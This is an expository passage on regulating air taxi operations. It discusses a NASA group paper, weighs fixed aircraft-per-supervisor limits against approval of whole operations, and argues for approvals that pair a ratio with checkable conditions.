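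In its paper on airspace, the group looked for changes to the operation that would let one person handle more aircraft. NASA describes three components. First, aircraft could use technology to fly much as pilots do under visual flight rules, with less need for a controller. Second, controllers could approve certain areas around airports in advance. Both would reduce voice calls. The third component is the move to a dedicated pilot mentioned earlier. However, the paper is not a consensus of the group, and its contributors want more research and testing first.

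The main objection to approving whole operations is that a fixed limit on aircraft per supervisor is easier to enforce. An inspector can count the aircraft on each supervisor's screen, but checking whether a company still works as it did when the regulator approved it takes much longer. The company might cut the colleague who handles emergencies or add a busier vertiport, and each change might seem too small to report. A fixed limit also protects supervisors, who can cite it to refuse when a manager asks them to take an extra aircraft.

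A company can stay within its approved supervision ratio while the supervisor's job gets harder. Three air taxis that take off again after five minutes take more work to supervise than three with long breaks between flights, but an inspector who only counts aircraft would not notice the difference.

The better approach is to assess the whole operation and write both a number and its conditions into the approval. A regulator might allow three aircraft per supervisor as long as a colleague is free to take over one of them, each flight has its own reserved alternative landing pad, and the supervisor handles no more than a set number of flights per hour. An inspector can check each of these conditions. If the colleague calls in sick, the limit could drop to two aircraft for that shift, and the company would know this before the first flight.
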